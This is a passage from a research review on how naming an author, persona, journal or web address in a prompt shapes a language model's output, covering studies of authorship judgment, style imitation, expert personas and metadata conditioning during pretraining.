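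Users also can't always rely on a model's stated confidence. For five of Lee's six models, it was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when accuracy was lower. In the much larger study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the author correctly 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. Lee used only three texts, chosen to defy stereotypes, so the larger study deserves more weight, but the results for one model don't carry over to another.

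### The Assistant as the default alternative

Judging whether a particular person wrote something requires some idea of who else might have written it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) investigated this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model made by Meta. The model first wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries in each of 23 personas, the same 22 plus the ordinary Assistant, and answered whether it had written them. The score was the probability of the answer "Me".

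Each persona's summaries got their highest score from that same persona, 0.78 on average. The scores between different personas were often lopsided. As a pirate, the model claimed to have written the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

When the Assistant was the judge, the pattern was fairly simple. It claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. G. compared these scores with two other measurements:

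- The first was how far the model's internal activations moved when it took on the persona. Across the 22 personas, this distance had a correlation of −0.88 with the Assistant's claims.
- The second was the entropy gap. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and the gap is the Assistant's entropy on a persona's text minus the persona's own. Its correlation with the Assistant's claims was −0.81.

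The two measurements had a correlation of +0.66 with each other. The Assistant, in short, disowned text from personas that were unlike it.

One might expect the dragon to judge the pirate's text by comparing its own entropy with the pirate's. For the most distinctive personas, that comparison predicted almost nothing. A different one worked better:

> ΔH = H(Assistant, text) − H(judge, text)

Here H is the model's average entropy per token when it reads the text in the given persona. The formula has no term for the pirate persona, which wrote the text. In the dragon persona, the model tends to claim it wrote a text when the text is more predictable in that persona than in the Assistant persona.

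G. then replaced the Assistant in the formula with each of the other personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 candidates. G. speculates that the model carries out something like a likelihood-ratio test in which the rival author is the Assistant by default, but the evidence for this is correlational. When G. used the results to predict the scores of a judge left out of the analysis, the correlation was a moderate 0.47.

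If this carries over to named humans, an assistant model asked whether Corbett wrote an article may be comparing her with an AI, though comparing her with another arborist might make more sense. The same study gives little reason to expect this of a base model. All the judging personas ran on the assistant version. G. cites earlier work in which base models could not recognize their own outputs, and reports from a companion study that they also can't tell when they are reading text they are currently generating. G. also tried the base version of Llama as the point of comparison for judges that resembled the Assistant, and it ranked only 11th to 19th. The Assistant's privileged position probably comes from assistant training, so tests on assistants could overstate how readily a base model would suspect an AI author.

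### Probes that researchers have proposed

Hubinger and colleagues describe a version of the byline probe that developers would build into training. They would put each document's web address and date inside a special tag at a random point in the text. After training, a user could insert the opening tag anywhere and read the model's prediction of where and when the text appeared. Because the placement is random, a tag's position would carry no information about the author, which removes one of the problems with the "AI writer" sample. The researchers also suggest tagging texts known to come from AI models, so that the same probe could show when a model is predicting text written by another model.

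The tags would be only as accurate as the information the data collectors had. If Corbett's magazine published an AI-written column under her name, the column would have the same web address as her real ones. If nobody detected the AI ghostwriting, the column would be tagged as human-written, and the model would learn to predict that tag.

A second proposal, *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, examines the model's activations instead of asking it questions. It argues that answers give only a lower bound on what the model knows about an author, since the model may hold information that no prompt brings out. The method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a long list of simpler features, most of them inactive for any given text. Researchers would run many texts by one author through the model and keep the features that stay active whatever the topic. They could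 then force author X's features to stay on while the model predicts a text by author Y. The loss in accuracy would measure how much the model normally relies on its guess about the author.

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In Laubrock's study, the probes found a clear difference between human and AI texts, but so did simple counts of word sequences, and the models made little use of this difference in their answers. Intervening on the features would test whether they affect the text the model writes.

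The third proposal, also from Hubinger and colleagues, is to show a model expert and amateur work on the same task and ask whether a human or an AI produced each. Researchers could compare the answers with how good humans and AIs are at that task. This would directly test whether high quality by itself makes a model predict an AI author, which is the central danger when a prompt asks for work beyond the named person's ability. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results from this test.

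*Art or Artifice?* (2023), the most closely related study, used human judges. Experts in creative writing labeled stories as expert, amateur or AI-generated, although none of the stories came from amateurs. One expert hesitated between amateur and AI-generated because both kinds of story tend to lack subtext. Weak fiction could therefore suggest an AI author in 2023, whereas in chess strong play suggested a machine, because the best players were machines by then.

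The explanations that Desai and colleagues collected hint at how current models would respond. Precise technical detail counted as a sign of human ideas, and in one story, grammatical mistakes were the deciding evidence for human prose. An expert's knowledge and an amateur's mistakes could therefore each point to a human, while the smooth, generic writing in between could point to an AI. A proper run would need some tasks that AIs do clearly better than people and some that they do worse. It would also need to use a base model and ask the question both before and after the work.

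## How closely a model reproduces a named writer's style and ability

If a prompt has Ines Corbett's name at the top, the model might reproduce her style, her opinions or her skill, possibly one without the others. It could write in her short, dry sentences while recommending a pruning method she has attacked for years. It could also state her views correctly but fail to recognize a fungus she would identify at a glance.

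A model reproduces Corbett's style if its new text is as hard to tell apart from her real columns as those columns are from each other. It reproduces her opinions if its answers to new questions match hers about as often as her own answers would match if she were asked twice. It reproduces her skill if its work is right about as often as hers, so a model that is right more often has also failed to predict her.

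Most experiments have measured style, probably because it is the easiest to test. Skill matters more to anyone who hopes to produce research with a named-author prompt, but there is much less evidence about it.

### Imitating celebrated authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. Three assistant models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author being imitated, a description of that author's style, and a detailed account of the new passage's content. Passages could be up to 450 words.

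The researchers also tried *fine-tuning*, which means continuing a model's training on a chosen set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors, cut the books into excerpts, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt. Then, for each author, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words. The training data excluded the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

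Readers saw one human imitation and one AI imitation, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on style | 29% | 74% |
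| Trained writers, on quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, on style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |

The study gives the fine-tuned percentages directly, and the prompted ones can be calculated from its odds ratios. The odds ratios make the difference look larger than the percentages do, because each divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which in effect counts the same preference twice. For trained writers judging style, the ratio rose from 0.16 with prompting to 8.16 with fine-tuning. A ratio of 8.16 means that they chose the AI passage about three times in four.

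Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay judges and decide each comparison by majority vote. Expert preferences reverse just as clearly in this version. With prompting, experts preferred the human passage in 72.0% of comparisons on style and 82.7% on quality. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI passage in 81.1% on style and 62.2% on quality.

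Fine-tuning seems to have worked largely by removing the assistant's usual voice. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among trained writers, frequent clichés partly explained why they preferred machine-looking passages less often, and this effect nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. The size of an author's body of work made little difference. The fine-tuned model beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors, at a median cost of $81 per author.

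This is a strong result about imitation, but it has two limits that matter for named-author prompts. The first is that the model was compared with other imitators, not with the original writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they couldn't use the original writers' passages because readers might have remembered them or found them online. The result therefore shows that the fine-tuned model got closer to Rushdie than a talented young writer did, but not that readers couldn't tell it from Rushdie.

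The other limit is that the instructions supplied the content. For a passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, they specified that the narrator buys a video recorder to tape the news on September 11 and keeps rewatching a woman's leap from the North Tower. The model only had to turn these events into prose. Someone who prompts for a new research article in Corbett's name wants the model to come up with the content too.

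### Imitating everyday writers

Ordinary people are harder to imitate than famous novelists. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, took news articles, emails, forum posts and blog posts by 400 people. They gave six assistant models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for a new version of that text in the person's style. A verification model then judged whether the new version and the real text had the same author. The researchers also ran the detector GPTZero on the results. These are the figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

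| Genre | Judged same author, no samples given | Judged same author, five samples given | Judged human by GPTZero, five samples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 97% | 20% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% | 21% |
| Blog posts | 10% | 21% | 19% |

The verifier accepted 94% of the news articles even when the model had seen none of the journalist's writing. The model worked from a summary of the article its output was compared with, so the shared subject matter probably explains most of that acceptance rate. Blogs are a better test of personal style, and the imitations of blogs mostly failed.

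In follow-up tests, increasing the number of writing samples in the prompt from two to ten made very little difference, and choosing samples on the same topic as the target text worsened the results. With emails, an attribution model put the right person among its top five guesses 69% of the time when the samples were random, but only 36% when they shared a topic. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow selection hides the variety in a person's writing. If so, five of Corbett's columns on different subjects would be a better prompt than five on lime trees.

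They also gave the model the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, and scored only the continuation, which is close to how one would prompt a base model. This apparently made the writing seem more human but not more like the author's. GPTZero classified more of the continuations as human-written in all four genres, with the share rising from 9% to 22% for blog posts. But the verifier judged fewer continuations to be by the same author in three of the four genres.

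Forensic linguists have stricter tools for this question, because courts sometimes need to know who wrote a message. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite one person's emails, text messages or tweets in the style of another, and ran six verification methods on the output. Each method produced a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the target as the author, and the great majority were negative. Emails came closest to passing as the target's writing, and tweets were the easiest to reject. No prompt was consistently better than the others, though they ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and passages and voted on them.

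Models newer than GPT-4o have not done much better. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, picked 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by each person and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. They used a model trained to recognize authors to measure how far the new review's style was from that of the real ones. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.26.

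Only Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.30, got closer to its targets than one reviewer typically is to another. It fell below the dividing line 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and 0% for GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2.

Gemini succeeded mostly by copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples, and 690 when the prompt forbade copying. The researchers found 58 such matches in total when they compared each reviewer's own reviews with one another. Some of Gemini's other sentences were close copies. One reviewer regretted buying "the Proctor-Silex", and Gemini kept the sentence but changed the product to "the off-brand torture device".

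Anyone who puts an author's earlier work into a prompt should therefore check the output for copied sentences before taking a good similarity score as a sign of good imitation. Gupta and Ishihara also found that the most consistent reviewers were the easiest to imitate, and that having a distinctive style had no reliable effect on this.

### Why readers accept what tests reject

Trained writers rejected prompted imitations, as did the statistical tests in the forensic studies. The writers accepted imitations from fine-tuned models, but none of these forensic studies tested fine-tuned text. General readers' judgments do conflict with the tests, because these readers saw no difference in style between prompted models and skilled human imitators.

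The reasons lay judges gave help explain this. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that these judges tended to reward clear, well-organized writing that was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. A reader like that is partly judging how pleasant the text is, and assistants write pleasant text. The lay judges also agreed with one another only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

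Even attentive readers mostly notice conspicuous features, while the tests measure habits that neither readers nor writers are aware of. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife Debbie and then emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists noticed that his had a different grammatical function from hers. A prompted model tends to make the same kind of mistake, reproducing an obvious feature but not how the writer uses it.

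Another such habit is reusing the same words and constructions, which people do far more than they realize. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the target's own writing in all three genres. The imitations also compressed less well, a sign of fewer repeated phrases. A reader may take this variety for good writing, but a method that counts a person's recurring phrases will find too few of them in the imitations.

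The pattern can reverse over many texts. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, gave three assistants only an author's name and a topic, and collected 300 poems from each model in the style of Walt Whitman. The ratio of different words to total words was 0.115 for Whitman's own poems and between 0.054 and 0.102 for the three sets of imitations. The two findings are compatible if a model avoids repeating itself within a text but draws on the same stock of words in every new one. Whitman often repeated lines, but he drew on a larger stock of words. In this study, a simple classifier using eight features could distinguish the imitations from genuine texts about as well as a large neural network.

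The forensic tests may be detecting AI writing in general. One of the six methods, LUAR, correctly rejected the imitated emails 69% more often than it rejected emails by other real people. An imitation should be harder to reject than an email by someone who isn't imitating anyone. Zeng and Nini think some of the methods may be picking up a general machine-like quality. If so, the results may reflect the voice of assistants more than how much a model has learned about a particular writer.

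The effect of a named-author prompt depends on how probable the model finds it that the named author wrote the text. If a model can name the author of an unsigned text, its judgments of authorship are probably closer to those of the forensic tests than to a general reader's. Prose that would satisfy Corbett's editor could still lower the model's probability that Corbett wrote it.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

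In 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his cooperation (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023). This is the best-known attempt to reproduce someone's opinions, and the closest of these experiments to the method this report covers, because GPT-3 had no assistant training. The training material was 15 books and 269 articles, about three million tokens. The prompt was a question labelled "Interviewer", followed by a line beginning "Dennett:".

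Dennett wrote answers to ten questions on subjects such as free will, consciousness and God, and the model answered each question four times. The researchers did not select answers for quality, but they discarded those that were too short, one that was potentially offensive, and one that described Dennett's views in the third person. The third-person answer is a small example of the model predicting a different author, in this case a commentator, even though the line was labeled with Dennett's name.

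Participants saw all five answers to a question and had to pick Dennett's. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

- The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. The researchers had expected at least 80%.
- The 302 readers of a philosophy blog were right 48% of the time.
- The 98 ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were right 24% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

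A search for shared strings of six or more words found only 21, nearly all of them book titles or stock philosophical phrases, so the model was not reciting.

As a test of how well the model reproduces Dennett's opinions, though, the design favors the model, because it had four attempts per question and needed only one tempting answer to mislead an expert. The model did less well in the ratings, where experts gave its answers an average of 2.34 and Dennett's 3.73 on a scale from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like").

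Some of the model's answers got Dennett badly wrong. When asked whether animals can suffer, it once said that chimpanzees probably can't, and compared treating them well to treating a stone well. Experts rated this answer 1.20, while ordinary participants rated it 2.18. Another answer, which called consciousness one of the "great unmeasured forces in the universe", sounded like a philosopher but not like Dennett. Experts also rated it 1.20, but ordinary participants rated it 3.59. Only readers who already know Dennett's views, and so have the least need for a model of him, can catch such an error.

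Experts also sometimes failed to recognize the real Dennett's answer. Asked whether a robot could have beliefs, he said that today's smart machines don't have them and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts picked this answer, while 11 picked a model-generated answer that was more favorable to the idea. Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with his early work, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence to it. People are not perfectly consistent, so a model's agreement with an author's published views is an imperfect measure of how well it predicts what the author will say next.

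Leaving the date out of a prompt can also cause mistakes. In an answer about free will, the model had Dennett say he was working on a book called *Freedom Evolves* that would appear next year. The book came out in 2003. The prompt had no date and the training texts covered decades, so the model could continue as the Dennett of 2002. That is a reasonable prediction of Dennett at that age, but not of Dennett in 2022, when he answered the questions. A prompt for Corbett's current opinions needs a current date.

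In a later study of ordinary people, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews and had it answer survey questions as each person interviewed. On the General Social Survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a better standard because it accounts for human inconsistency, but answering survey questions is very different from exercising professional judgment. Dennett had also written about most of his ten subjects for decades, so a proper test of predicted expertise would use questions that the expert first considered after the model's training data ended. Such tests are hard to find.

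### Do base models imitate people better?

Base models may plausibly imitate a named writer's style more closely, because they lack the strong default voice that assistant training gives a model. Much of the failure in the style experiments seems to come from that voice. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on one author's books, the clichés mostly disappeared and so did the experts' objections.

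There is little direct evidence beyond anecdote on whether base models imitate a named writer better than assistants do. One blogger writes that a friend spent a lot of time getting different models to imitate the blogger's style, and reported that using a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, mattered most. This account is second-hand, covers a single writer and includes no scores. The Dennett experiment fine-tuned a base model but did not compare it with an assistant. None of these imitation experiments gave the same task to a base model and to the assistant built from it. This comparison would be easy to run with openly available models, and the forensic tests would be a good way to score it.

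### Whether an expert's name brings expertise

Telling an assistant to be an expert generally doesn't improve its answers, though it should if predicting a better author gives better work. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* summarizes a December 2025 study by the business school's Generative AI Labs. The study tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Expert roles didn't consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, while roles that implied little knowledge often lowered it.

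So a role can reduce a model's ability more easily than increase it. This makes sense for an assistant, because its training already pushes it towards the best answer it can give. Adding the word "expert" to the prompt therefore helps little, while asking it to play a small child can make its answers worse.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short role and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks that another model graded out of ten, expert roles lowered the average score by 0.65 points for coding but raised it by 0.60 for science and engineering and by 0.65 for extracting information from a text.

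According to the researchers, the roles improved tone, format and attention to instructions, which the grader rewarded, but interfered with recall and strict reasoning. In one example, a small model had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least three with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it made a mistake at the start, adding three and six to get nine outcomes.

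These studies tested generic roles, such as "a maths expert", on assistant models, so they do not show how well named-author prompts work, especially on base models. An untuned base model predicts whatever kind of author the document suggests, and many people who write about probability online get it wrong. A prompt could therefore improve or worsen a base model's answers more than an assistant model's.

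An older result on code illustrates the second possibility. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on public code. When the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could. Adding an instruction to write correct code did not solve the problem. The gap between performance with good examples and with buggy ones grew as the models got larger. A file full of bugs is evidence of a careless programmer, and a better predictor makes more use of that evidence. By the same logic, a clumsy passage in Corbett's name should lower the quality of everything the model writes after it, even with Corbett's byline on the text.

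Chess allows a cleaner test because players have numerical ratings. Digital records of games usually start with a header that gives the players' names and ratings, much like a byline that also states the author's skill level. People who test language models at chess often list grandmasters in the header to try to get stronger moves, but careful measurements of how much the names and ratings alone contribute are scarce.

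There is better evidence that a predictor tracks skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models only to predict the next character in records of real games. The models learned to estimate the players' skill, since strong and weak players make different moves. Karvonen then changed the models' internal activations in the direction that corresponded to higher skill, and their win rate rose by up to 2.6 times. The models could already play better, but had been predicting the moves of weaker players. Although Karvonen changed activations rather than the prompt, the result supports the idea that a pure predictor can perform below its ability to match the author it infers.

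The model's own ability and its estimate of the author's ability therefore both limit the quality of a named-author continuation. If a model has learned nothing about tree diseases, adding Corbett's name to the prompt won't supply that knowledge. If it has learned more than she knows, a faithful prediction will leave some of that knowledge unused. Imitation is also harder because published writing leaves out most of the work behind it. Corbett may spend three weeks digging up roots before she writes the sentence that identifies the cause. The model has to produce that sentence without the investigation, so it can easily name the wrong cause in the same confident tone.

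### Typical work and best days

Even when the model is capable enough and infers the right author, it will mostly produce that author's typical work. Suppose one in 20 of Corbett's columns is outstanding. In the formula for the mixture of authors, the term p(x | a, b) covers everything she might write after this opening, so about one in 20 faithful continuations should be outstanding, and using her name alone does not raise that share.

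Hubinger and colleagues propose conditioning the model on a researcher's best days. The model would still predict text that the human researcher could have written, but that text would be among the researcher's best work.

How well this works depends on the evidence that marks a day as good. Let g stand for such a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives:

> p(x | a, b, g) = p(x | a, b) × p(g | x, a, b) / p(g | a, b)

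The model weights each possible continuation by how likely the evidence in the prompt would be if Corbett had written that continuation. For example, if a notice of a trade association's annual prize appeared above 80% of her outstanding columns and 1% of her ordinary ones, including it in the prompt would raise the share of outstanding continuations from 5% to about 81%. If the prompt instead included a line from the magazine calling the column "thoughtful", which its editors attached to 80% of the outstanding columns and 40% of the ordinary ones, the share would rise only to about 10%. Such praise is weaker evidence because the model has seen a lot of it above mediocre writing.

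The best evidence of quality in a prompt would be hard to produce without doing good work. The opening paragraphs of one of Corbett's outstanding columns would qualify, since the rest of the column is probably as good. A research group could also keep dated notes, mark the days that led to results, and fine-tune a model on the notes and marks together. Prompting for a marked day would then correspond to a real difference in the data. The marks would need to record the results of the work. If researchers marked days that merely felt productive, they would train the model to predict enthusiasm.

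The main difficulty is that a writer's best work is rare, so the model has few examples to learn from. Stronger evidence of quality also points to work that Corbett was less likely to have written, which makes other possible authors matter more.

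## Naming a journal, organization or website

An *institutional prompt* looks like a document from a journal, organization or website. A prompter can ask for better work than Ines Corbett usually writes by naming the magazine instead of her. The magazine's name suggests everyone who might write for it, plus the editors who choose what to print, rather than one writer with one voice who only sometimes does outstanding work.

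For a text x and a venue v, the editors' choice adds a second factor to the prediction:

> p(x | published in v) ∝ p(x | submitted to v) × p(v accepts x)

The first factor covers many writers, so the prompt leaves the voice fairly open, apart from any house style. The second factor can raise the standard. Suppose half the articles submitted to Corbett's magazine are sound, and the editors accept 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. About 89% of the published articles will then be sound, although no contributor has improved. A model can learn this higher rate from the published articles, without any information about the editors.

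This selection gives little evidence of whether a human or an AI drafted an article. Editors who judge only the text are as likely to accept a given article from an AI as from a human, so acceptance doesn't change the odds that an AI wrote it. Selection can even raise the share of AI articles across the whole magazine. Suppose AIs write 10% of the submissions, and 90% of theirs are sound, compared with 50% of the human ones. The editors will then accept 73% of the AI submissions and 45% of the human ones, so AIs will have written about 15% of the published articles.

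### The "ARC Technical Report" sample

Hubinger and colleagues also put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) had not directly addressed the heading when prompted with it alone, but with the prefix it wrote an introduction saying that the report presents a full solution.

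The researchers concluded only that the model seemed to assign a higher probability to a solution, or at least a claim to have one, in an ARC report. They couldn't tell whether the text was the model's best attempt. The sample they print is only an introduction, which promises "a set of principles and strategies" without stating any.

The researchers ran each prompt once, always taking the model's most probable token, and printed their first attempt. That rules out picking the best of many tries and shows that a label can change the most probable continuation. It doesn't show how much more likely a real attempt became, or which words made the difference. "Technical Report" might have been enough, since such reports often begin by announcing a result. Testing those two words alone, and then with an invented laboratory's name, would help separate the explanations. An earlier version of the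 example used a future date instead of the ARC label, but the researchers dropped it when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

There is also no evidence that the label works on a base model. Text-davinci-003 had been trained with human feedback, which could have made it more likely to attempt whatever a heading described. The researchers tried some of their prompts on the base model davinci, but with the same method of choosing tokens, it mostly repeated itself or recited memorized text. They give no separate result for the ARC version.

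### Putting a web address before the text

Hubinger and colleagues left open whether metadata from reliable sources would make a model more accurate. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text, and trained the model to predict only the text. For the last 10%, they left the domains out so that the model would also work without them.

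They then chose an address to suit each of ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some of the addresses were invented, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a test of common knowledge. These are the average scores for models with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Training | No address in the prompt | Suitable address | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7 | 55.8 | 0.1 |
| With addresses | 56.7 | 57.2 | 0.5 |

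Those prompts included five solved examples, which already indicate what kind of document the model is continuing. Without examples, the address made more difference. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model trained with addresses scored 60.9% under factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% under boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. It scored 54.7% with no address, so most of the 7.3-point gap came from the trivia site. The 1.1-point drop under 4chan could be due to chance on 1,000 questions. On three other tests, the gap between the two sites was 4.0 to 4.6 points.

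The researchers also had the models write 4,096 short texts, starting from either an empty prompt or en.wikipedia.org, and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The Wikipedia address lowered the average toxicity of both models, and the model trained with addresses ended up with the lower score. The standard model probably responded because Wikipedia's address, unlike factquizmaster.com, appears in ordinary web pages often enough for a model to learn what kind of text goes with it.

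Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so a second group's results are useful. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of similar size on different data, mixing in text without addresses throughout. Training with full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it contained none. Adding a suitable address to the five-example prompts raised the score by another 0.5 points, the same gain that Gao and colleagues found. But when Fan and colleagues copied the earlier study's training schedule, their model did no better than a standard one. They thought the different data, models or test software might explain this. There is therefore more support for the small benefit of adding a suitable address at test time than for the benefit of that schedule.

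Fan and colleagues also tried exaggerating the effect of a label. At each step, they sampled the next token x from a distribution proportional to:

> p(x) × [ p(x | label) / p(x) ]^γ

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and the researchers mostly used 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(label | x) / p(label), which measures how strongly the token suggests that label. Raising it to the power 1.5 counts this evidence one and a half times. The output should then show the typical features of the chosen kind of page more strongly than real pages of that kind do. The researchers point out that it is also no longer the model's own prediction. A named-author prompt sampled this way would therefore lose the guarantee that each possible author keeps the same average share.

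### Trusted sources or related documents

These results could mean that the models have learned which sources to trust, or only which documents belong together. The invented addresses favour the second explanation. No model could have learned that factquizmaster.com is reliable, because the site wasn't real, but the words "fact" and "quiz" in its address suggest the kind of page on which correct answers follow questions.

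In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string during training, so all Wikipedia pages shared the same meaningless code. The model scored 56.7, the same as with real addresses. It scored 56.6 with short topic labels written by another model, and 56.2 with only the endings of addresses, such as "org". Labels therefore seem to help a model learn efficiently as long as they sort documents into fairly narrow groups.

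This is consistent with the result for invented addresses, because the random codes were tested without any address in the prompt. They show what labels contribute to learning. A model trained on random codes couldn't interpret a new one, so steering with an invented address depends on the real words in it.

The researchers offer two hypotheses about trust and leave the question open. One is that the model learns to give more weight to documents from useful sources. The other is that it only organizes its training data better, without learning which groups are good.

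In experiments by Fan and colleagues, telling a model that a page was good helped no more than telling it the page's topic and format. A model trained with quality scores gained 0.4 points when the prompt included "Quality Score: 5", while a model trained with topic and format labels gained 0.8 points when the prompt included a matching label. The comparison slightly disadvantages the quality label, because the training data included only pages already rated 3 or higher.

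*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, found that quality scores did speed up training when they were more finely graded. It also tested the parts of a web address separately. Training with the full address gave an average of 47.7, the domain alone 47.2, the rest of the address alone 46.9, and standard training 46.7. The domain identifies the institution and the rest usually reflects the topic, so the institution's name seems to add something that the topic doesn't.

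The same study trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. When a model had been trained with web addresses, the classifiers could more easily predict a document's quality score and which of 13 Guardian writers had written an article. These models evidently connect sources with quality. But the quality score was an automatic rating of how educational a page looked, so a fluent page full of mistakes could score well.

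A model's trust in a source may only mean it has learned that true statements are common in that source's documents. That would be enough to improve its answers on a quiz, but it would also make the model repeat the source's mistakes, such as a myth about tree roots that Corbett's magazine has printed for 20 years.

Assistant models do seem to have learned to favour some kinds of source over others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The newspapers had no reputations of their own, because their names combined typical titles, such as "Herald", with fictional places.

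Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Asking a model how credible a journal is therefore doesn't reliably predict how the journal's name will affect its output.

Real outlets require a different test, because a model must have learned each one's record. *Learn2Discern*, a 2026 benchmark described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), attributes altered answers to real news sites that have outside reliability ratings. It separates models that misjudge a site from those that judge it correctly but don't use that judgment enough. A prompt that names a journal could fail in either way, since the model might not have learned that the journal is careful, or might have learned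 this and still write carelessly under its name.

### When training with labels makes guessing harder

Training with source labels can make a model worse at inferring the source when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this with an artificial language in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Five choices, each between two sets of rules, gave 32 possible grammars, and labels in front of a sentence could reveal some or all of the choices. The researchers hid the labels on half of the training sentences. After training, they gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled sentences and measured how often the models finished them grammatically.

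| Labels shown in training | 5 symbols in the prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The explanation uses the same kind of mixture as the one for possible authors. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the hidden label, then:

> p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) × p(j | x)

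A model that receives the label in training gets good practice at continuing a text from a known source, but less at working out the source from the text. Classifiers trained on the models' activations supported this account. After five symbols, they recovered the labels only about as well as chance from the models that had seen three or five labels in training. By 50 or 100 symbols, most of the difference from the unlabelled model had disappeared.

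This suggests that a base model trained with web addresses could be unusually bad at guessing the author of a two-line prompt with no address. Supplying the address or several paragraphs of text should help. The classifiers in *Beyond URLs* fit this pattern, since they recognized Guardian writers better and read the activations after as many as 100 tokens. But the artificial language is much simpler than English, so the prompt lengths at which the models recovered don't apply directly to English.

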